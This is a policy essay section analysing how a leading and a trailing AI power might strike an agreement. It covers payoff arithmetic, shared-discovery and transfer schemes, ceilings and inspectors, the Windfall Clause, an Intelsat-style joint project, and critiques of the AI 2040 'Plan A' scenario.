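Suppose AI is worth a total of 100 to the two sides if there is no catastrophe, and nothing to either if there is one. A race has a 30% chance of catastrophe, and the leader expects to win three quarters of the benefits. Racing is then worth 0.7 × 75 = 52.5 to the leader and 17.5 to the follower. An agreement that cuts the chance of catastrophe to 10% raises the expected total from 70 to 90, but the two sides still have to divide it.

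| Terms | Leader | Follower | Who refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No agreement** | 52.5 | 17.5 | |
| **Full parity** | 45 | 45 | Leader |
| **Plain freeze** | 76.5 | 13.5 | Follower |
| **Freeze, and the leader transfers 10** | 66.5 | 23.5 | Nobody |

Under the freeze, the follower gets 15% of the benefits instead of 25%, because it gives up its chance of overtaking the leader. Any transfer to the follower of between 4 and 24 points would make the freeze acceptable to both sides. Terms that both sides would accept can still be unfair. With a transfer of 5, for example, the leader would keep 19 of the 20 points that the agreement adds.

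The range of transfers acceptable to both sides depends on their beliefs. If both thought a race had a 12% chance of catastrophe instead of 30%, the range would shrink from 20 points to 2. Even at 30%, no transfer would be acceptable to both if the leader expected 85% of the benefits from a race and the follower expected 45%. They would demand 59.5 and 31.5 points, a total of 91, from an agreement worth 90.

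Transfers also fail if each side cares mainly about its rank. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* (2026), Mowshowitz discusses critics who expect China to accept equality in AI but never American superiority, and who expect the United States to insist on staying ahead. If they are right, he thinks the two countries probably could not agree on a deal unless the United States got a lot in return. He adds that many past agreements looked impossible until governments suddenly had enough reason to sign them.

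People who disagree about the future can sometimes agree on terms that depend on future events. Mowshowitz quotes a suggestion by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, that people who fear AI and people who doubt the danger should agree in advance on warning signs, such as unemployment above 25%, that would make a slowdown more acceptable. Both sides could sign because each would expect to be proved right. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone would honour such a promise, since people have ignored supposed red lines before.

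### Sharing discoveries instead of paying

The two conditions must continue to hold after the parties sign, so Stafford and Trager propose shared discoveries instead of payments. In a draft for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, they name the idea after the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use civilian nuclear technology and checks that they are not building bombs.

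In the model, two states can do research at a cost of 1 per period. Each discovery brings benefits in every later period. The states split these benefits equally if both know the discovery, and the leader keeps them all if only the leader knows it. Research sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Any discovery beyond the frontier may turn out to be transformative AI, which ends the race, rewards the winner and imposes a lasting cost on the loser.

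Under the agreement, only the leader does research. Each time it makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays the same. If the leader withholds a discovery or the follower starts its own research, the agreement ends and both race. The follower saves the cost of research and receives technology that the leader has already tested, which means fewer accidents for everyone.

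The leader has an incentive to withhold discoveries. In one of the paper's numerical examples, keeping a discovery secret instead of sharing it gives the leader an extra 0.45 per period, or about 8.6 in total after discounting. If the follower then resumes research, the additional accidents reduce the leader's payoff by less than 3. The leader therefore keeps sharing only if it also seriously fears being overtaken.

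That fear depends on how far ahead the leader is. In this example, the agreement works only when the gap is two discoveries. At a gap of one, the follower would rather race, because it has a good chance of winning, and at three or more, the leader would rather withhold. With other values, the agreement works over a wider range of gaps, and if discoveries bring small enough benefits, a distant follower drops out without any agreement.

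Higher stakes can make the bargain easier to reach. If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the follower becomes willing to give up the race whatever the gap between them, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share. This result is unusual and depends on the follower still being able to threaten to win.

Sharing works where payments fail because it preserves that threat. Payments collapse most easily when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. The follower can then predict when the leader will be far enough ahead to stop paying, so it plans to resume the race before that point. The leader foresees this and stops paying earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier stage, so neither side can rely on any payment. In other cases payments work and sharing does not, including some where discoveries are rare enough for payments to last a long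 time.

### Keeping the bargain without inspectors

Stafford and Trager test the bargain by removing monitoring from one side at a time. In one version, the follower can do research in secret. It cannot make much use of its discoveries without revealing them, and an accident would expose it. Because the follower already receives the leader's older discoveries, the main benefit of secret research is a chance of reaching transformative AI first. If transformative AI is distant, or accidents are likely or damaging, that chance isn't worth the expense.

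In the other version, the follower cannot see what the leader has discovered. The leader therefore promises to share a discovery at fixed intervals, and the follower only has to check that it arrives. Bad luck can still end the agreement, because a leader that has made no progress may have nothing left to share, and the follower cannot tell this apart from cheating.

Agreements may still need inspectors despite these results. Stafford and Trager find cases in which secret research benefits the side that does it, and they expect that real agreements will often need a way to detect large violations. The model also treats the harm of losing as a fixed number, but a government that expects defeat to mean subjugation may refuse to accept defeat whatever it is offered in return.

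The greater drawback for a follower is that the bargain only stops the gap from growing, and the leader doesn't share the last discovery, the one that produces transformative AI. By the test for entrenchment, this is better than paying the follower to stop advancing but worse than a common ceiling. It suits a long period in which ordinary AI matters a great deal and dominance is still far off.

Stafford and Trager's historical example is the Non-Proliferation Treaty. By the end of 1966, the superpowers had agreed on terms that dealt only with stopping the spread of nuclear weapons. Countries without the bomb then insisted on access to civilian nuclear technology, and several were close enough to building a bomb that their signatures mattered. The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, rejects the idea that the treaty was a bargain, because the United States had not committed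 itself to helping the countries that gave up nuclear weapons and was willing to help some that stayed outside the treaty.

### Ceilings and neutral inspectors

A common ceiling at the leader's present level is the simplest limit that binds the leader first. Once the follower has caught up, the parties can raise the ceiling for both at the same pace.

The leader is the harder party to persuade. In the first example of this section, it would prefer parity to racing only if the chance of catastrophe in a race were above 40%. An agreement can reduce what the leader gives up by leaving existing products alone. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes to halt dangerous advances but preserve access to current AI applications that are safe.

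A leader that helps set the ceiling can push for one that favours it. Suppose a leader at 100 gains 10 points a year. If its experts persuaded everyone that 115 was safe, the ceiling would not constrain it for another year and a half. The parties could instead set the ceiling at the level of an existing model and require evidence from safety researchers on both sides before raising it.

Someone also has to check compliance. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" differ, but according to Lawfare, such an agency could copy the nuclear one by setting safety standards, inspecting, handling emergencies and helping countries share information. Chatham House's *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) argues that nuclear-style safeguards would fail because AI is intangible and spreads easily, especially as open-source software. It argues instead for an approach like that of the US Food and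 Drug Administration, which decides whether companies may sell a drug.

Chatham House's objection is strong for models that people have already downloaded, but weaker for frontier training, which needs large numbers of physical chips. A drug regulator has a different limitation because it depends on a government that can punish companies, and nobody has that authority over the United States and China.

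The leader and the follower might both accept a neutral inspectorate if it revealed little more than whether each side was complying, but it would be hard to keep neutral. Whoever funds it can threaten its budget, and the leader's laboratories will employ many of the people qualified to be inspectors. Majority voting would do little to protect a follower with few allies, as the Soviet Union complained in 1946. Each side could instead appoint half of the inspectors and agree on a panel from other countries to settle their disputes. This would make it harder for the leader to control the findings, but it would also make it easier for either side to delay them.

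### Promising a share of the winnings

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a commitment by AI companies to give away part of their future profits if these become extraordinarily large compared with the world economy. Suppose world output is $120 trillion a year and a company promises 20% of any annual profit above 1% of that, or $1.2 trillion. If its profit reached $3 trillion, it would owe 20% of the $1.8 trillion above the threshold, or $360 billion.

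A company can easily make such a promise before it knows whether it will win, because it pays nothing if the profits never come and would still be immensely rich if they did. A laggard that signed the same clause would promise part of a fortune it probably won't make in return for a claim on the winner's fortune. The clause also makes winning slightly less valuable, though probably not by enough to stop anyone from racing.

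The winner could undermine the clause by reporting low profits, moving income to an affiliate, or choosing recipients that served its own interests. Outside accountants and a separate board could prevent much of this while courts still had power over the company. They could do little once the company, or a government backing it, had gained a decisive strategic advantage.

A clause in which a company promises to benefit humanity also gives a rival state no definite claim. In an agreement between states, the clause would have to name the follower as a recipient and make the follower's continued restraint conditional on payment. It would then have the same weakness as any other payment to the follower. The clause therefore suits rival companies under one legal system better than rival governments.

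### Joint ownership and terms that expire

The parties could also jointly own the most advanced AI. *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), from the research organisation Forethought, describes a precedent in satellite communications. In 1964 the United States, European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat to own and run a global satellite system. Members invested money and paid to use the system. They received a return on their investment and free access to all the inventions and technical data. They could win contracts in proportion to their investment, but only if their price and quality were competitive.

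Votes depended on use of the system, which gave the United States 60.1% at first, and its share could never fall below 50.5%. But on 14 kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5% of the votes, so it had to win over at least some Europeans. For some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement fell to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly that share, so the Europeans could delay these decisions but not block them permanently.

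The United States could have built the system alone. It chose partners because it wanted a propaganda victory over the Soviet Union, and imposing the system on other countries would have undermined that. The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, realised that they lacked the technology, and negotiated the best terms they could get. Their position was closer to that of American allies in AI today than to China's. The Soviet Union launched its own, much smaller system in 1971.

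A leader can take control of a jointly owned project through its votes or through the company that does the work. A private American company, COMSAT, managed Intelsat for its first 15 years. The owners as a group may also abuse their power over everyone else. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* calls for an international project that has a monopoly on developing AGI and makes it harder for the leading country to become a dictatorship. But *Thoughts on AGI and world government* points out that outsiders would find it harder to threaten a consortium than a single country, because the consortium would have more military power and might control the whole chip supply chain.

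Followers can also pool their resources without the leader. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) proposes that what it calls bridge powers form such a partnership, modelled on the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN. It estimates that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing power, so the partnership would start far behind. It could still improve its members' terms in a later agreement, since a follower with a credible project of its own can refuse a poor offer. If no agreement follows, though, the partnership would add another competitor to the race.

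Intelsat's founders also agreed that its first terms would be temporary. The United States got a quick agreement that favoured it, and in return promised to negotiate permanent terms, which it expected to be less favourable. The permanent terms took effect in 1973. They capped the US share of the vote at 40%, ended COMSAT's role as manager after a transition, and gave members a procedure for setting up separate regional systems.

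An AI agreement could likewise use an expiry date to satisfy a leader now without fixing its advantage for good. If every limit is due to lapse on that date, the stronger party can demand better terms for renewing, and both have reason to prepare for rapid development once the race resumes. It would be safer to let only the unequal terms expire, such as extra votes for the leader or restrictions on the follower's chips, while the safety limits and inspections continue until the parties replace them. Intelsat worked in roughly this way, because its permanent terms had to keep the principles of the interim ones.

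A leader would accept an expiry date on its privileges if it valued an early agreement more than keeping them later. It could still turn the agreement to its advantage by making renewal the default, or by using the years before expiry to build a lead that no longer depended on the privileges.

### Plan A

The most detailed proposal is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in July 2026. It recommends a course of action rather than predicting one. In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

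In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the scenario, the two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips and trace an estimated 98.5% of existing ones. They move the chips to data centres that each side can audit. Companies keep training and selling AI under a capability ceiling that rises at the same rate for both countries. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI is roughly as capable as the most brilliant humans, and use those systems to work on alignment. Companies must publish their algorithms, so the follower catches up in knowledge as well.

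To deter cheating, the agreement would build in enforcement by sabotage. Each country would put its data centres where the other could destroy them, with American ones in Mongolia and Chinese ones in Canada. The chips would also need regular permission from the other country to keep running.

China has reason to sign because it is losing the race and would gain from an enforced tie. America has less reason to sign. Astral Codex Ten explains that the scenario assumes a wise American government, while its rivals have to behave realistically. The plan therefore assumes that the leader has enough reason to join. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the concessions most attractive to Beijing are the ones most likely to make Washington refuse, and that verification cannot solve this.

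China might refuse too. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the plan, notes that China leads in batteries, electricity, industrial robots and many other technologies, and doubts that an eight-month lag in AI would make it accept such an invasive agreement. One of the plan's creators replied that if China did catch up, the United States would have more reason to want a deal. That is true, but there may never be a time when both sides believe they are losing.

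According to the same critique, Plan A has no procedure for settling disputes. In one episode of the scenario, the American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten each other until they agree to ban a new training method. Bans are expected to cover whatever most countries, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe, which would let a stronger party turn its power directly into rules. Other countries get access to AI and a share of the wealth, but almost no vote. The two governments could also see most of what people do with AI, because the monitored data centres would run nearly all of it. Plan A could therefore protect China from American dominance and still entrench both governments over everyone else.

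Its penalties may not protect China well either. According to Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, by 2040 the United States would have 35% of the world's computing power and China 20%. Each country would also store some chips in proportion to the computing power it had before the deal, when the United States had ten times as much as China. If the United States cheated and China destroyed the data centres on both sides, China would fall from about half of America's computing power to a tenth, so it would have a strong reason not to carry out its threat. Equal reserves would correct this, though the United States would have to give up the insurance of a larger reserve.

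Forethought's main objection to Plan A is that if the agreement failed, an intelligence explosion could happen very quickly. Plan A holds back software but lets computing power grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast. At that rate, one that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Forethought leans towards restricting hardware first and letting software improve slowly. That would make a collapse less dangerous, but it might require developers to use AI systems whose reasoning is harder for people to read.

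The AI Futures Project is aware of the problem and has its own reasons not to wait indefinitely. Agreements can end, and Astral Codex Ten points to New START, the American-Russian nuclear treaty that lapsed in 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which lasted barely two years. A secret project using the 1.5% of chips that inspectors missed might also succeed after a little more than a decade. Plan A is meant to finish its most dangerous work before either happens.

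### Helping the follower without arming it

The most serious objection to all these terms is that a stronger follower may be dangerous. If an agreement collapses after the follower has caught up, the race resumes at close to parity, which is the most dangerous position in some models of AI races. The follower may also be an authoritarian state. Anthropic warns that if such regimes overtook the United States, their AI systems could automate repression on a large scale. Forethought fears that a decisive Chinese advantage would probably lead to a single global dictator, and considers this more likely if Plan A fails than if nobody had tried it. It still thinks the plan reduces the risk of an AI takeover by much more than it increases this risk.

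Supporters of sharing can reply that the benefits a follower needs do not have to include the most advanced AI. A leader could share revenue, medicines that AI helped to discover, safety techniques, or access to models a generation old. In the example at the start of this section, a transfer of 10 points satisfied the follower but left it far from parity.

Civilian nuclear technology shows how hard it can be to separate the safe parts of a technology from the dangerous ones. Stafford and Trager cite studies that found that countries that received civilian nuclear help were more likely to pursue weapons, although one of those studies also found that countries in the Non-Proliferation Treaty were less likely to start a weapons programme. General-purpose AI would be even harder to divide in this way.

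Withholding frontier capability also makes the leader's promise less believable. Stafford and Trager treat access to AI through the leader's servers as a way to compensate the follower, because the follower can use the technology without learning how it works. The leader can cut off that access once it is far enough ahead. The follower would be safer with things it could keep, such as the weights of older models, chips that inspectors allow it to use only for running those models, or money that a third country holds and releases on schedule. These would preserve less of the follower's power to resume the race than new discoveries would, but the leader could not withdraw them all at once.

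The reply therefore answers the worry about a close race better than the worry about repression. A follower that receives only older models stays behind, so the two rivals would not necessarily be level if the agreement collapsed. But a year-old model may be good enough to read citizens' messages, and even shared revenue can free money for the police. A democratic leader could offer medicines and safety research before models or chips, and make some benefits depend on how the follower uses them. The Chinese government would probably see conditions about its domestic rule as a threat to its power, so it would want more in return for accepting each one.
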